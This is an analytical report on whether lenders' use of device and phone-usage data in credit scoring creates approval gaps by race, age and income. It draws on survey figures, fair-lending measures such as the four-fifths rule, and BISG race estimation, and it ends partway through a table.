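Evidence on whether such data widens access to credit elsewhere is mixed. *Financial Inclusion and Alternate Credit Scoring* (Alok, Agarwal and colleagues, 2022), the published version of the Indian study, estimates that phone data could extend credit to people who have no credit scores without worsening defaults. This estimate comes from a simulation, and nobody knows how rejected applicants would have repaid. Puri (2025), who co-wrote the German study, sees little evidence that American fintech firms have widened access as promised.

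### How far the German results apply

The shop's customers owed a few hundred euros, due within two weeks. Car loans and mortgages last for years, and borrowers may default because of a divorce or job loss that was not predictable from their phone.

Berg and colleagues have some indirect evidence that the footprint matters over longer periods. They checked how bureau scores had changed among customers who returned to the shop, usually more than a year later. If the footprint had originally implied a default rate one percentage point higher than the score did, the score later fell by about 0.3 points, controlling for its starting level. This is a noticeable change because the scores are tightly bunched, but it doesn't show how much the device contributed.

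The default rates also cover only customers the shop had approved, partly based on their digital footprints. An Android user with several other warning signs would not be in the data. Differences in default rates between devices might therefore be larger among all applicants than among approved customers.

Perhaps the most serious limitation is the age of the data. In 2015 and 2016, 57% of the scorable orders came from desktop computers and only 11% from phones. If most people now shop and borrow on their phones, using one can't set a borrower apart as it did then. The model's weights might not hold in the US either, even for phones from the same period. Bureau scores are less accurate there, so device data could add more.

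Customers might also change their behaviour, for example by applying from a borrowed laptop if they learn that phones count against them. Berg and colleagues found little sign that the digital footprint's predictive power faded during their study, but few shoppers had any reason to think about their footprint.

### The phone and how people use it

A lender with access to a phone can learn much more than its brand. In *Behavior Revealed in Mobile Phone Usage Predicts Credit Repayment*, Björkegren and Grissen (2017) studied 7,068 customers of a South American telecom company who switched from prepaid plans to monthly bills, which gave each of them about $30 of credit a month. Eleven percent defaulted, meaning they were more than 15 days late and the company cut them off.

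Björkegren and Grissen turned records of calls and texts into about 5,500 measures of behaviour, such as how regularly people used their phones and how far they travelled. Among customers with credit files, their models had AUCs between 61% and 76%, compared with 51% to 57% for models based on credit bureau data. The records didn't include handset models, so Björkegren and Grissen couldn't test whether owning an iPhone predicts repayment.

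The higher AUCs fell when Björkegren and Grissen tested the models on a later period. One dropped from 76% to 60%, apparently because the model had picked up patterns peculiar to certain weeks. Models that compared only customers who had switched in the same week started at 62% or 63% and stayed close to that. All of the models still did better than the bureau data.

At the lender in the Indian study, adding detailed call patterns to the other phone data raised the AUC to 66% among borrowers with call records, whereas the iPhone variable had added only 0.3 points. So a lender may improve its predictions more by looking at how people use their phones than at which phones they own. However, call patterns could also differ between protected classes, and they are far more intrusive. Björkegren and Grissen left out the identities of people's contacts because they were reluctant to suggest that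 someone's chance of a loan should depend on whom they know.

### Lenders that use device data

Berg and colleagues collected examples of companies using digital footprints, mostly from company websites and press reports up to about 2018. Klarna, a Swedish firm that lets online shoppers pay later, said it collected device type, operating system and screen resolution to decide which payment methods to offer. Kreditech, a German company that lent in emerging markets, used device data and operating systems in its scoring. Admiral, a British insurer, charged drivers with Hotmail addresses more, though for car insurance rather than credit.

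The American examples are vaguer. ZestFinance, which supplied credit scores, considered applicants' spelling, use of capital letters and time of day. The 2018 working paper by Berg and colleagues also names Earnest, an online lender, among firms that had announced using digital footprints. Neither example mentions the type of phone, so they don't establish that American lenders scored people by it even then, and they are too old to show what lenders do now.

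Lenders in developing countries have relied on phone data more openly. *Fintech and Credit Scoring for the Millennial Generation*, a set of slides by Agarwal, Alok and colleagues (2019), identifies the lender in the Indian study as CASHe, which collected the phone's operating system, apps and call records. Björkegren and Grissen worked with a telecom company that adopted a scoring system similar to theirs after the pilot. They count more than 68 digital credit products that followed M-Shwari, a Kenyan service launched in 2012, and describe the products' scoring methods as similar. Most of this evidence concerns how borrowers use their phones rather than which phones they own.

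A company may also collect device data to detect fraud. Before October 2015, the German shop accepted almost everyone for smaller orders, but it still refused customers if, for example, numerous accounts came from the same device. This kind of check requires recognising a particular device, whatever its type. If a lender's privacy notice mentions "device information", we can't tell from that alone whether the type of phone affects credit scores.

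Fraud detection and credit scoring can overlap. About 9% of the defaults among the German shop's scorable customers were fraud, and the footprint helped to predict those too. Excluding them lowered the footprint's AUC only from 69.6% to 69.1%, so it was mostly predicting ordinary failures to pay. But a fraud model that treated Android phones as a sign of fraud could also produce an approval gap, since the applicants it rejects don't get loans either.

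## How device ownership differs by race, age, sex and income

How much device use differs between protected classes in the United States depends on which kind of device data the lender collects.

The best current figures come from *Americans’ Use of Mobile Devices in 2026* by Pew Research Center, a nonpartisan polling organisation. Pew surveyed 5,511 adults online, by post or by phone between 30 January and 18 June 2026.

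| | Own a smartphone | Own a smartphone but have no home broadband |
|---|---|---|
| All adults | 91% | 16% |
| White | 91% | 13% |
| Hispanic | 92% | 23% |
| Black | 88% | 19% |
| Asian (English speakers only) | 96% | 16% |
| Men | 92% | 15% |
| Women | 91% | 17% |
| Aged 18 to 29 | 97% | 24% |
| Aged 30 to 49 | 97% | 14% |
| Aged 50 to 64 | 91% | 12% |
| Aged 65 and over | 79% | 16% |
| Household income under $30,000 | 80% | 29% |
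| $30,000 to $69,999 | 91% | 18% |
| $70,000 to $99,999 | 96% | 12% |
| $100,000 or more | 98% | 7% |

### Owning a smartphone

Black adults are three points less likely than White adults to own a smartphone, and women are one point less likely than men. The survey's overall margin of error is 1.8 points, and it is wider for any single group, so both differences could be due to chance.

Adults aged 65 and over are 18 percentage points less likely to own a smartphone than adults under 50, a gap six times as large as the one between Black and White adults. A lender that takes applications only through an app therefore probably has its clearest problem with age rather than race. Another 14% of adults aged 65 and over have a cellphone that isn't a smartphone, and the lender could reach them by taking applications over the phone.

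The gap between the highest and lowest income bands is also 18 points. ECOA protects people on public assistance, many of whom presumably fall in the lowest band.

These gaps used to be much wider. *Smartphone Ownership 2013*, an earlier Pew report (Smith, 2013), found that 56% of adults owned a smartphone, but only 18% of those aged 65 and over did. Young adults were very likely to own one whatever their income, while older owners were mostly well-off.

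The racial gap was reversed in late 2014, when 83% of Black mobile subscribers had a smartphone, compared with 74% of White ones, according to Nielsen's *Smartphone Owners Are as Diverse as Their Devices* (2015). A likely reason is that White Americans are older on average, and older people were slower to buy smartphones. If age still lowers the White ownership rate, the gap between Black and White people of the same age may be more than three points today.

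### Relying on a phone to get online

The racial gaps are larger in the share of adults who own a smartphone but don't pay for broadband at home. That share is 10 percentage points higher among Hispanic adults than among White adults, and 6 points higher among Black adults. These gaps matter for any model that scores phone applications below desktop ones, as a model fitted to the German shop's orders would.

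Adults under 30 are the most likely to rely on a smartphone for internet access. Those aged 65 and over are close to the average, partly because many older people without broadband have no smartphone either. An app-only lender therefore disadvantages older people, while a lender that marks down applications sent from phones disadvantages the young more. A statistically sound scoring system may lawfully score applicants lower for being young, so the second lender's greater legal risk probably comes from the gaps by race.

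Lack of broadband at home is an imperfect proxy for applying by phone. Some people without it use a computer at work or in a library, and many people with a fast connection at home will apply on their phones. If everyone who relies on a phone applied on it, along with 60% of all other adults, then 65% of White adults and 69% of Hispanic adults would apply by phone. That gap is 4 points, compared with 10 points for reliance on phones. The more common phone applications become overall, the less a lack of broadband affects who applies by phone.

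Pew's estimate of the share of Hispanic adults who rely on a phone also fluctuated, from 20% in 2023 to 28% in 2025 and 23% in 2026, which looks more like survey noise than a real change. The order of the groups is more reliable, since White adults have been less likely to rely on a phone than either Black or Hispanic adults in every year with data since 2013.

### iPhone or Android

No recent survey of a random sample of Americans seems to report iPhone and Android ownership by race. This is a serious gap because the usual argument about device data and race depends on Black and White Americans owning different phones. The latest such survey appears to be Pew's from spring 2013, which reached 2,252 adults by calling randomly generated phone numbers.

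*As it turns 6, a look at who uses the iPhone* (DeSilver, 2013) reported that 16% of Black cellphone owners had an iPhone and 42% had an Android phone, while White and Hispanic owners were about equally likely to have an iPhone or an Android phone. Counting only these two kinds of phone, iPhones made up about 28% of those owned by Black cellphone owners and about half of those owned by White cellphone owners. Black Americans had taken up Android early. Pew Research Center (2011) found that 26% of Black cellphone owners had an Android phone, compared with 12% of White owners.

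Nielsen's figures for late 2014 come from a larger survey of more than 30,000 people a month, mostly online. About 40% of Hispanic smartphone owners had an iPhone and 54% had an Android phone. Among Asian and Pacific Islander owners, 48% had an iPhone and 47% had an Android phone. Nielsen did not give these figures for Black or White owners.

These figures are out of date. In Pew's 2013 survey, 43% of smartphone owners had an iPhone. By September 2025, iPhones made up 58% of the American smartphone market, according to ConsumerAffairs' *How Many Americans Own A Smartphone?* (2026). The racial gap in iPhone ownership could have narrowed, stayed the same or grown, depending on how many of the new owners are Black.

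In a newer market research poll for Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, Ipsos (2019) asked 1,007 adults about their phones. The poll took two days, which suggests that Ipsos used an existing panel of respondents rather than a fresh random sample. The last column below leaves out people who have no smartphone, another kind of smartphone, or both an iPhone and an Android phone, since a model that compares iPhones with Android phones only covers people who use one or the other.

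| | iPhone | Android | iPhone share of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 46% | 41% | 53% |
| All other races | 40% | 53% | 43% |
| Men | 43% | 45% | 49% |
| Women | 45% | 45% | 50% |
| Aged 18 to 34 | 48% | 47% | 51% |
| Aged 35 to 54 | 50% | 44% | 53% |
| Aged 55 and over | 35% | 44% | 44% |
| Household income under $50,000 | 27% | 58% | 32% |
| $50,000 to under $100,000 | 47% | 43% | 53% |
| $100,000 or more | 60% | 31% | 66% |

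In the last column, the gap is 34 points by income, 10 by race, 9 between the middle and oldest age groups, and almost zero by sex. The racial difference in Android ownership was statistically significant, but the smaller difference in iPhone ownership was not.

Ipsos put everyone who isn't White into one group, which may hide a larger gap between Black and White adults. According to the chapter headings of a 2019 report by the market research firm Mintel, iPhones are popular among Asians and White women, while Android leads among men and other minority groups. If that is right, Asian iPhone owners raised Ipsos's figure for "all other races".

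Some health studies record both participants' race and the phones they use. In *Comparative Assessment of Multimodal Sensor Data Quality* (2024), Black participants made up 6.2% of iPhone users and 18.1% of Android users, which works out to about 25% of Black participants using an iPhone, compared with 52% of everyone else. *Assessing the Attitudes and Perceptions Regarding the Use of Mobile Health Technologies* also found iPhones less common among Black kidney donors than among other donors, but only four of its iPhone and Android owners were Black.

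These people volunteered for health studies, so we can't use their phones to estimate what share of all Black Americans own iPhones. But the difference is in the same direction in the health studies as in Pew's old random sample, so Black Americans are probably still less likely than White Americans to own an iPhone. Any precise figure for the gap would be a guess.

There is even less evidence on the model and age of people's phones. Nielsen asked people for the manufacturer and model of their main handset, but its reported results by ethnicity covered only operating systems.

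American ownership figures also can't be used for other countries, or the reverse. In Britain, Accent's *Mobile Consumer Survey* found that women were significantly more likely than men to use an iPhone, a difference that barely appears in the Ipsos poll. *A comparison of self-reported COVID-19 symptoms* covers users of a health app whose largest known groups lived in Germany, India and South Africa. In that sample, 62.5% of Android users were under 40, compared with 41.5% of iPhone users. Some of that gap may reflect which countries the users came from, but it is a good reason not to assume that German shoppers with Android phones resemble American ones.

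### What a phone reveals about income and race

In *Coming apart?*, Bertrand and Kamenica (2020) offer another way to measure how strongly phones are linked to income and race. They studied whether American social groups were growing apart culturally, and measured the distance between two groups by how well a computer could guess which one a person belonged to. Their data on consumer behaviour came from a yearly market research survey from 1992 to 2016, which asked between 15,000 and 22,000 people aged 20 to 64 about thousands of products and brands.

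For each comparison, Bertrand and Kamenica drew a sample with equal numbers from both groups, so that blind guessing would be right half the time. They fitted three kinds of model to 70% of the sample and combined the predictions. They counted how often the combined model guessed correctly for the remaining 30%. To rank single items such as owning an iPhone, they guessed that every owner belonged to the group where ownership was more common and every non-owner to the other.

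In 2016, iPhone ownership alone correctly predicted 69.8% of the time whether someone was in the top or bottom quarter of household income. No other brand was as predictive in any year of the data. Some broader categories were slightly more predictive, including having travelled within the continental US (71.6%) and owning a valid passport (70.7%).

This accuracy can be turned into an ownership gap. The guess is right for rich people who own an iPhone and for poor people who don't. As each group is half of the sample:

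accuracy = ½ × (share of rich who own one) + ½ × (1 − share of poor who own one)

This simplifies to one half plus half the gap in ownership. An accuracy of 69.8% therefore means that iPhone ownership differed by about 40 percentage points between the top and bottom quarters. Not owning an Android phone was a much weaker sign of being rich, with an accuracy of 58.9% and a gap of 18 points. In 2016, low income seems to have reduced iPhone ownership more than it increased Android ownership, perhaps because some poorer people had no smartphone at all.

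The link between device ownership and income is better supported than the link with race. In a 2013 Pew survey, 49% of cellphone owners with household incomes of $150,000 or more had an iPhone, compared with 25% of all cellphone owners. *Sociodemographic characteristics of missing data in digital phenotyping* (2021), a study of health research done through people's phones, attributes the evidence on iPhone users' higher incomes to "non-scientific market surveys", but Pew's survey used a random sample.

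Owning an iPhone or Android phone was a much weaker predictor of whether someone was White. Neither is among the ten brands that Bertrand and Kamenica list as the best predictors of race in 2016. The tenth brand had an accuracy of 55.7%, so the accuracy for both phones must have been no higher. By the formula above, the gap in ownership between White and non-White people was at most about 11 points in this survey. That fits the Ipsos poll three years later, which found gaps of 6 points for iPhones and 12 for Android phones.

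Like the Ipsos figures, the 11-point limit compares White people with everyone else, so the gap between Black and White people could be much larger. The limit also isn't quite comparable to the 40-point gap by income, because the income comparison leaves out the middle half of the population, where people are harder to tell apart.

Two phone companies were on the list. Using Verizon predicted that a person was White with 60.2% accuracy, the highest of any brand, and not using T-Mobile did so with 55.9% accuracy. These figures imply gaps of about 20 and 12 points. A website can often detect which company's network a phone uses, so a lender that drops the operating system but keeps the network may have kept the input more closely tied to race.

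Using answers about all products and brands combined, the models correctly predicted whether a person was White about 79% of the time in 1992 and 87% in 2016. Most of the increase came in the 1990s and early 2000s, largely before the iPhone existed. No single brand in 2016 did better than 60.2%, so the higher accuracy came from combining many weak signals. But the models used more than 7,000 answers about things such as pets, baking chips and torches. A lender that records a few facts about an applicant's device has nothing comparable, though one that analyses card purchases might come closer.

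For *How Unique is Whose Web Browser?* (2024), Berke, Bacis and colleagues collected browser data from 8,400 Americans in December 2023, along with their age, sex, race and income. The data included the operating system, screen resolution, time zone, language and the "user agent", a line of text that identifies the browser and its version. A lender's website can read the same details. The paper showed that a model can infer gender, age, income level and race from such data.

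That result is for many details used together, so it doesn't show how much the operating system reveals by itself. The participants were paid volunteers from Prolific, an online survey platform, and about a third of people in the wider study declined to share their browser data. Women were significantly less likely to share than men. But Berke and colleagues published the dataset, so anyone can tabulate operating systems by race for a much more recent group of Americans than Pew's. The dataset might be more useful to lenders than another ownership survey because it records the device a person was actually using.

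### Applicants are not a sample of all adults

Applicants for a particular loan may own quite different phones from the general public. In the health study where 25% of Black participants used an iPhone, the usual link between iPhones and higher income was reversed. About 34% of iPhone users had incomes below $25,000, compared with about 25% of Android users. Roughly half of the participants were in their twenties or younger, so many of the poorer iPhone users may have been students. A lender that specialises in student loans could see the same reversal among its applicants.

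How an organisation finds people can also change the mix of races, incomes and phones among them. *Recruitment and Retention in Remote Research* describes a health study that recruited in two phases. The share of Black participants rose from 8% in the first phase to 14% in the second, and the share with incomes under $50,000 rose from 43% to 59%. Two-thirds of the study's iPhone users joined in the first phase. A lender that moves its advertising from one website to another could similarly change both the racial make-up of its applicants and the phones they use, even if its credit model stays the same.

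Ownership gaps may also shrink once income is held fixed. In the Ipsos poll, 27% of adults in the lowest income band owned an iPhone, compared with 47% in the middle band and 60% in the highest. Suppose group A has 30% of its members in the lowest band, 30% in the middle and 40% in the highest, while group B has 50%, 30% and 20%. If race made no difference within any band, 46% of A and 40% of B would own an iPhone, the same figures Ipsos reported for White adults and everyone else. Because the income shares are invented, this example shows that income could easily explain the racial gap, but not that it does.

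Income is a less convincing explanation for the gap that Pew found among Black cellphone owners in 2013. Smith notes that people at different income levels were then about equally likely to have an Android phone. Lower incomes could have explained why few Black owners had iPhones, but not why 42% had Android phones when only 28% of all owners did. Hispanic owners, who also had lower incomes on average than White owners, were evenly split between iPhones and Android phones. Something besides income probably influenced which phones Black Americans bought, perhaps marketing, the choice of network or what friends and family used.

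Holding income fixed can also make a gap larger. Men and women in the Ipsos poll owned iPhones at nearly the same rate. If the women had lower household incomes, they must have been more likely to own an iPhone than men with the same income.

The gap at equal incomes is the more useful one for a lender that already has income in its model and is considering dropping phone type. When the lender refits the model without phone type, income picks up the part of its effect that income can account for. Dropping phone type will therefore barely change the difference in two groups' average scores if members with equal incomes own the same phones, and will change it more the more their phones differ. No published survey of American phone owners appears to report iPhone and Android ownership by race within income bands, so a lender would have to measure this gap among its own applicants.

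## From an ownership gap to an approval gap

A lender can approve two groups at nearly the same rate even if they tend to own different phones. The size of the approval gap that an ownership gap produces depends on how much weight the credit model gives the phone and on the lender's cutoff.

### One ownership gap, two results

In an invented example, 60% of group A and 45% of group B, the protected group, own a certain phone. A lender that approves every owner and refuses everyone else approves the two groups at those same rates. The adverse impact ratio is the protected group's approval rate divided by the comparison group's, which here is 45% / 60% = 0.75.

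Another lender uses the phone as one input among many. Its applicants' scores on everything else follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 50 points, identical in both groups, and owning the phone adds 20 points. The cutoff is the average score before the bonus, so half of the non-owners pass. Owners pass even if they are up to 20 points below that average before the bonus, and 65.5% of them do. The approval rates are:

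A: 0.60 × 65.5% + 0.40 × 50% = 59.3%

B: 0.45 × 65.5% + 0.55 × 50% = 57.0%

The ratio is now 0.96, although the ownership gap is the same 15 points. Two rules lie behind these numbers:

phone's effect on the difference in mean scores = weight × ownership gap = 20 × 0.15 = 3 points

difference in approval rates = (owners' approval rate − non-owners' approval rate) × ownership gap = 15.5 × 0.15 = 2.3 percentage points

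The first rule holds for any model that adds up points, but the second holds only if the groups are otherwise alike. No bonus, however large, could push the ratio below 0.91 at this cutoff, because half of the non-owners would still pass. That limit doesn't apply to a rule that rejects all non-owners.

Both groups gain from the bonus here only because the lender kept its cutoff the same. If the groups are equally large and the lender wants to keep approving half of all applicants, it has to raise the cutoff by about 10.5 points. B's approval rate then falls from 50% to 48.8%, and A's rises to 51.2%.

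A bonus of 0.4 standard deviations is plausible. Berg and colleagues' model of the German furniture shop's data included the bureau score and had an AUC of 73.6%. In that model, Android and iPhone users differed by 0.38 in the log-odds of default. If predicted log-odds are normally distributed with equal variance among defaulters and repayers, that AUC implies a standard deviation of about 0.9, so the difference between phone users was also roughly 0.4 standard deviations. No comparable weight from an American lender seems to be public.

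### What each measure misses

Employers have long used 0.8 as a warning threshold for the adverse impact ratio. This "four-fifths rule" comes from the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which federal agencies adopted in 1978 for decisions such as hiring and promotion. In *Limitations of Four Fifths Rule*, Raghavan and Kim (2026) give the example of a practice that selects 67% of Black applicants and 90% of White applicants, which fails the rule because the ratio is 0.74. They note that computer scientists often treat the rule as a measure of compliance with discrimination law.

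In lending, the four-fifths rule is only a rule of thumb borrowed from federal employment guidelines, since neither ECOA nor Regulation B contains it. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission may soon withdraw the rule for employers too. It planned to rescind parts of the guidelines, with final action projected for November 2026, according to the National Law Review. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reported that the proposal had gone to the White House for review.

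The ratio also depends heavily on how selective the lender is. Here is the invented 20-point phone again, with three different cutoffs:

| Cutoff | A approved | B approved | B's approval rate ÷ A's | B's refusal rate ÷ A's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 points below the average | 98.6% | 98.4% | 1.00 | 1.16 |
| At the average | 59.3% | 57.0% | 0.96 | 1.06 |
| 100 points above the average | 4.2% | 3.7% | 0.89 | 1.01 |

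A lender that approves nearly everyone will almost always pass the four-fifths rule. If it approved 99% of A and 96% of B, the ratio would be 0.97, but it would refuse members of B four times as often as members of A.

The standardized mean difference is the gap between two groups' average scores divided by the standard deviation of scores. It does not depend on the cutoff, so it is 3/51, or about 0.06, in every row of the table. That makes it useful for a lender that sets interest rates by score. But two groups can have the same average score and different spreads, and then their approval rates will differ at most cutoffs.

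*Using effect size measures to reform the determination of adverse impact*, an article about employment, recommends that a small standardized difference should rule out a finding of adverse impact, even if the difference is statistically significant. That seems too lenient for selective loans. If B's average is 0.2 standard deviations below A's, conventionally a small effect, the adverse impact ratio is 0.84 with a cutoff at A's average and 0.61 with a cutoff two standard deviations higher.

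By convention, an approval gap is statistically significant if chance alone would produce one at least as large less than 5% of the time. The gap between 59.3% and 57.0% becomes significant at about 3,400 applicants per group, and the gap between 60% and 45% at about 85. So a ratio of 0.75 might not be significant at a small lender with 50 applicants per group, while a ratio of 0.96 would be highly significant at a big bank.

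Courts haven't settled how large a gap must be in practical terms. In *Jones v. City of Boston* (2014), an employment case, a federal appeals court accepted a 1% difference in selection rates as initial evidence of disparate impact. In *Frazier v. Garrison I.S.D.* (1993), another federal appeals court dismissed a 4.5% difference as trivial.

Lenders therefore tend to use several measures together. *What is Disparate Impact Testing* (2023), a guide by the consultancy Charles River Associates, lists adverse impact ratios, standardized mean differences, cumulative distribution functions (which give the share of each group scoring below any given number) and comparisons of how well the model predicts outcomes for each group. In *Differential Validity in Fair Lending* (2025), Caro, Gillis and Nelson argue that fair lending has traditionally neglected differences between groups in how well models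 predict outcomes, because it has focused narrowly on approval rates and interest rates.

### When the phone overlaps with other inputs

So far, owning the phone has been unrelated to the rest of the score. Suppose instead that owners tend to earn more, and that their incomes already give them 50 extra points on average. Without the phone as an input, the lender approves 84.1% of owners and 50% of non-owners, which comes to 70.5% of A and 65.4% of B. Adding the 20-point bonus raises the approval rate to 75.2% for A and 68.9% for B.

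The phone bonus still adds 3 points to the difference in mean scores, but it now widens the approval gap by 1.2 percentage points instead of 2.3. Most owners would pass without the bonus. It changes the decision only for owners who would otherwise fall up to 20 points short of the cutoff, and there are now fewer of them.

Overlap also changes the phone's weight, so the rule has to use the weight from the lender's full model rather than the raw difference in default rates between phones. Adding other variables can shrink the weight or, as in the German data, increase it.

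An input can also narrow a gap. If members of B score lower on everything else but own the phone more often, the bonus moves the two groups' average scores closer together.

### The calculation with real ownership shares

The table below applies the invented lender's two policies to American survey figures. The first three rows use Pew Research Center's 2026 survey, the fourth uses the 2019 Ipsos poll, and the last uses Pew's 2013 survey.

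| Device trait | Comparison group | Protected group | Ratio if required | Ratio if worth 20 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Owns a smartphone (2026) | White, 91% | Black, 88% | 0.97 | 0.99 |
| Owns a smartphone (2026) | Under 50, 97% | 65 and over, 79% | 0.81 | 0.96 |
| Doesn't rely on a smartphone to get online (2026) | White, 87% | Hispanic, 77% | 0.89 | 0.98 |
| iPhone rather than Android (2019) | White, 53% | All other races, 43% | 0.81 | 0.97 |
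| iPhone rather than Android (2013) | White, about 50% | Black, about 28% | 0.56 | 0.94 |

Strictly requiring a phone brings the approval ratio below four-fifths only with the 2013 figures, which are too old to rely on. When the phone is one input worth 20 points, the ratio never falls below 0.94. But average score differences add up across inputs. Ten inputs that each create a 3-point gap in the same direction create a 30-point gap together, whether or not they are correlated.

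These ratios also rest on the assumptions that applicants resemble the general public and that the groups differ only in their devices. An app-only lender wouldn't see the 0.81 ratio for older people in its own records, because people without smartphones never apply. It could approve every applicant and report a ratio of 1.

### Estimating race from names and addresses

All these measures require the lender to know who belongs to which group. Age is on most loan applications. Race usually isn't, except for mortgages, so lenders and regulators estimate it, most often with a method called Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG). It works in three steps:

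1. Look up the applicant's surname in a Census Bureau table, which gives the racial make-up of people with that name.
2. Find the applicant's neighbourhood, and work out what share of each racial group's total population lives there.
3. For each group, multiply the two numbers, then divide by the sum of the products so that the probabilities add up to 100%.

As a formula:

P(race | surname, place) = P(race | surname) × P(place | race) / (sum of the same product over all races)

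As an invented example, suppose 50% of people with an applicant's surname are White, 45% are Black and 5% belong to other groups. The applicant's neighbourhood is home to 1 in 10,000 of all White Americans, 4 in 10,000 of all Black Americans and 1 in 10,000 of everyone else. Multiplying the two numbers for each group gives products in the proportions 0.50 (White), 1.80 (Black) and 0.05 (other), so the applicant has a 77% chance of being Black and a 21% chance of being White. A variant called BIFSG also multiplies by a third number for the applicant's first name.

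The multiplication assumes that surname and place are unrelated among people of the same race. Xin, Hooker and Huang (2026), in *How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits*, point out that relatives who share a surname often live near one another, which breaks this assumption. *Productionized Fairness Measurement Under Privacy Constraints* (2026), which describes a system that uses BISG, adds that BISG's six racial categories are narrow.

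BISG has an overall error rate of about 15% among Florida voters, according to *STRATA* (2025), but an average like this hides large differences between groups. Xin and colleagues tested BIFSG on 1.85 million North Carolina voters who had stated their race when registering. They gave each voter the label with the highest probability, and about 81% of the labels were right. Their counts show that the method correctly labelled 91% of White voters but only 65% of Black voters. It labelled another 32% of Black voters as White.

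### How these errors distort a measured gap

Mislabelling mixes the groups, which usually makes them look more alike. Suppose a lender approves 60% of White applicants and 45% of Black applicants, a true ratio of 0.75, and mislabels them at the same rates as in North Carolina. Leaving out other groups, about 23% of the people it labels Black are then White, and 11% of those it labels White are Black. The lender would measure approval rates of 48.4% for Black applicants and 58.3% for White applicants, a ratio of 0.83, so it would appear to pass the four-fifths rule even though its true ratio fails.

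That calculation assumes that mislabelled people are approved at the same rate as everyone else of their race, which is probably wrong because the labels depend partly on where people live. A Black applicant in a mostly White suburb is more likely to be labelled White, and may also be richer than the average Black applicant. If so, the people the lender labels Black are poorer than Black applicants as a whole, and the measured gap is larger than the real one.

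Xin and colleagues found both effects when they matched the voters to average car insurance premiums for their ZIP code, age and sex. Black voters' premiums were $2.66 a month higher than White voters' when race was self-reported. Mixing alone would have shrunk this difference to $1.71, but using estimated race increased it to $3.42. These premiums vary by race only through ZIP code, age and sex, so this is close to a worst case for a method that uses addresses.

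In credit studies, the errors have both understated and overstated disparities. *STRATA* cites research on small-business loans in which the errors biased measured approval gaps by up to 43%. Xin and colleagues describe that bias as an underestimate, but they also cite two mortgage studies in which BISG exaggerated disparities. This uncertainty mattered when the CFPB used estimated race in enforcement cases against car lenders, beginning with Ally Bank in 2013. Critics questioned whether such estimates could support large penalties.

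Cruder estimates of race can hide a problem altogether. In *Credit Access in the United States*, Bakker, DeLuca and colleagues (2026) linked the credit records of more than 25 million people to census and tax data that gave each person's race. Among people aged 35 to 42 with a VantageScore 4.0 of 650, 61% of Black borrowers fell seriously behind on a debt within four years, compared with 47% of White borrowers. VantageScore's own analysis, which relied on the racial make-up of ZIP codes, had found no such bias. Bakker and colleagues reproduced that result and traced the discrepancy mainly to the ZIP code method.

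Instead of assigning each applicant to one group, a lender can count them partly towards every group, in proportion to their probability of belonging to it. The resulting estimates can still be biased. If a Black applicant and a White applicant have the same name and neighbourhood, they have the same weight in each group's average, so any difference between them disappears. *Principled Frequentist Estimation of Racial Disparity in Credit Approval under Unobserved Race* (2025) stresses that this bias matters in practice.

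*ℓBISG* (2026) recommends combining the probabilities with a newer technique, BIRDiE, which corrects the bias by using surnames to separate the effect of race from that of location. BIRDiE assumes that a surname has no link to the outcome once race, location and other recorded facts are known. This assumption may fail in lending. For instance, Mexican and Cuban Americans are both classed as "Hispanic" but may differ in surnames and incomes. Other researchers report a range of possible gaps instead of a single number, which is less convenient but more accurately reflects what names and addresses can establish.

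If the Black applicants whom a lender mislabels as White are richer and more likely to own iPhones than other Black applicants, the lender's estimate of the racial gap in iPhone ownership will be too large. Random mislabelling makes the estimate too small. A bank that also makes mortgages can use its mortgage customers, whose race it has on file, to check which effect is stronger.

### Compared with what?

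A device variable that widens the approval gap in one model can narrow it in another, depending on what the lender would have done without it. Suppose a lender approves 60% of scorable applicants in both group A and group B, and refuses everyone without a credit score. If 10% of A and 20% of B have no score, the lender approves 54% of A and 48% of B, so the ratio of B's approval rate to A's is 0.89. The lender then uses device data for unscorable applicants only, and approves 50% of those in A and 40% of those in B. The ratio among unscorable applicants is 0.80, but the overall approval rates rise to 59% and 56%, and the overall ratio rises to 0.95.

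This is the best argument for device data, but it works only if members of B are much more likely to lack a score. If 10% of each group had no score, the same policy would lower the overall ratio from 1 to 0.98, although more people in both groups would get loans. The argument also fails if the lender uses device data for people with full credit files, because the lender could have scored them without it.

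The CFPB (2025) estimates that 2.7% of American adults had no credit record in December 2020, and another 9.8% had a record too thin or too old to score. That is about 32 million people in all. It also corrected its widely cited estimate of adults with no record in 2010 from 11% to 5.8%, because its old data had left out people with only deferred student loans, debts in collection or closed accounts. The new estimates have no breakdown by race.

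Who counts as unscorable also depends on which score is used. The Minneapolis Fed's *Why do some people pay loans on time?* reports a claim that VantageScore 4.0 covers 94% of adults, compared with 87.5% for the score in the CFPB's estimates. Bakker and colleagues find that about 91% of people have a credit report by age 30, with little difference by race. Having a report doesn't guarantee a score, but this finding is a reason to doubt that missing files explain much of the racial gap in access to credit.

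Black Americans' scores are much lower, however, averaging 621 in 2020 compared with 719 for White Americans. Bakker and colleagues attribute such gaps mainly to missed payments in early adulthood, most often on phone, television, electricity and gas bills. People who missed payments already have a credit history, so device data can't help them by filling in for a missing one. It might still help a lender find the applicants who are safer than their records suggest.

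Blattner and Nelson's *How Costly is Noise* suggests how much that could matter. They linked TransUnion credit records for 50 million people to marketing data and property records, and estimated race with a method similar to BISG. They counted anyone who fell at least 90 days behind on another debt within two years as a defaulter. The scores predicted default with an AUC of 86.3% for non-minority mortgage applicants and 80.5% for minority applicants.

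Using a separate model for each group hardly changed this kind of difference, and neither did giving both groups equal influence on a shared model. By contrast, scores had an AUC of 72% for people with one or two accounts and 85% for people with 10 to 14. Differences in how thick, varied and clean the files were accounted for 46% of the gap in AUC between minority and non-minority applicants. Blattner and Nelson suspect that part of the rest comes from less stable incomes, which a better file wouldn't fix.

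To estimate how noisy credit scores affect approvals, the researchers modeled a lender that combines the score with everything else it knows. They needed to know how applicants near the cutoff would repay, so they looked at the extra loans banks make just before examinations under the Community Reinvestment Act, a 1977 law that encourages lending in poorer areas. Default rates among these marginal borrowers were similar, at 6.9% for minority borrowers and 6.3% for others, which suggests that lenders weren't holding minority applicants to a stricter standard.

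| Information available to the lender | Non-minority approved | Minority approved | Ratio | Minority applicants' rate of mistaken refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As in the actual market | 54.5% | 37.4% | 0.69 | 9.7% |
| Credit score only | 53.6% | 37.4% | 0.70 | 14.0% |
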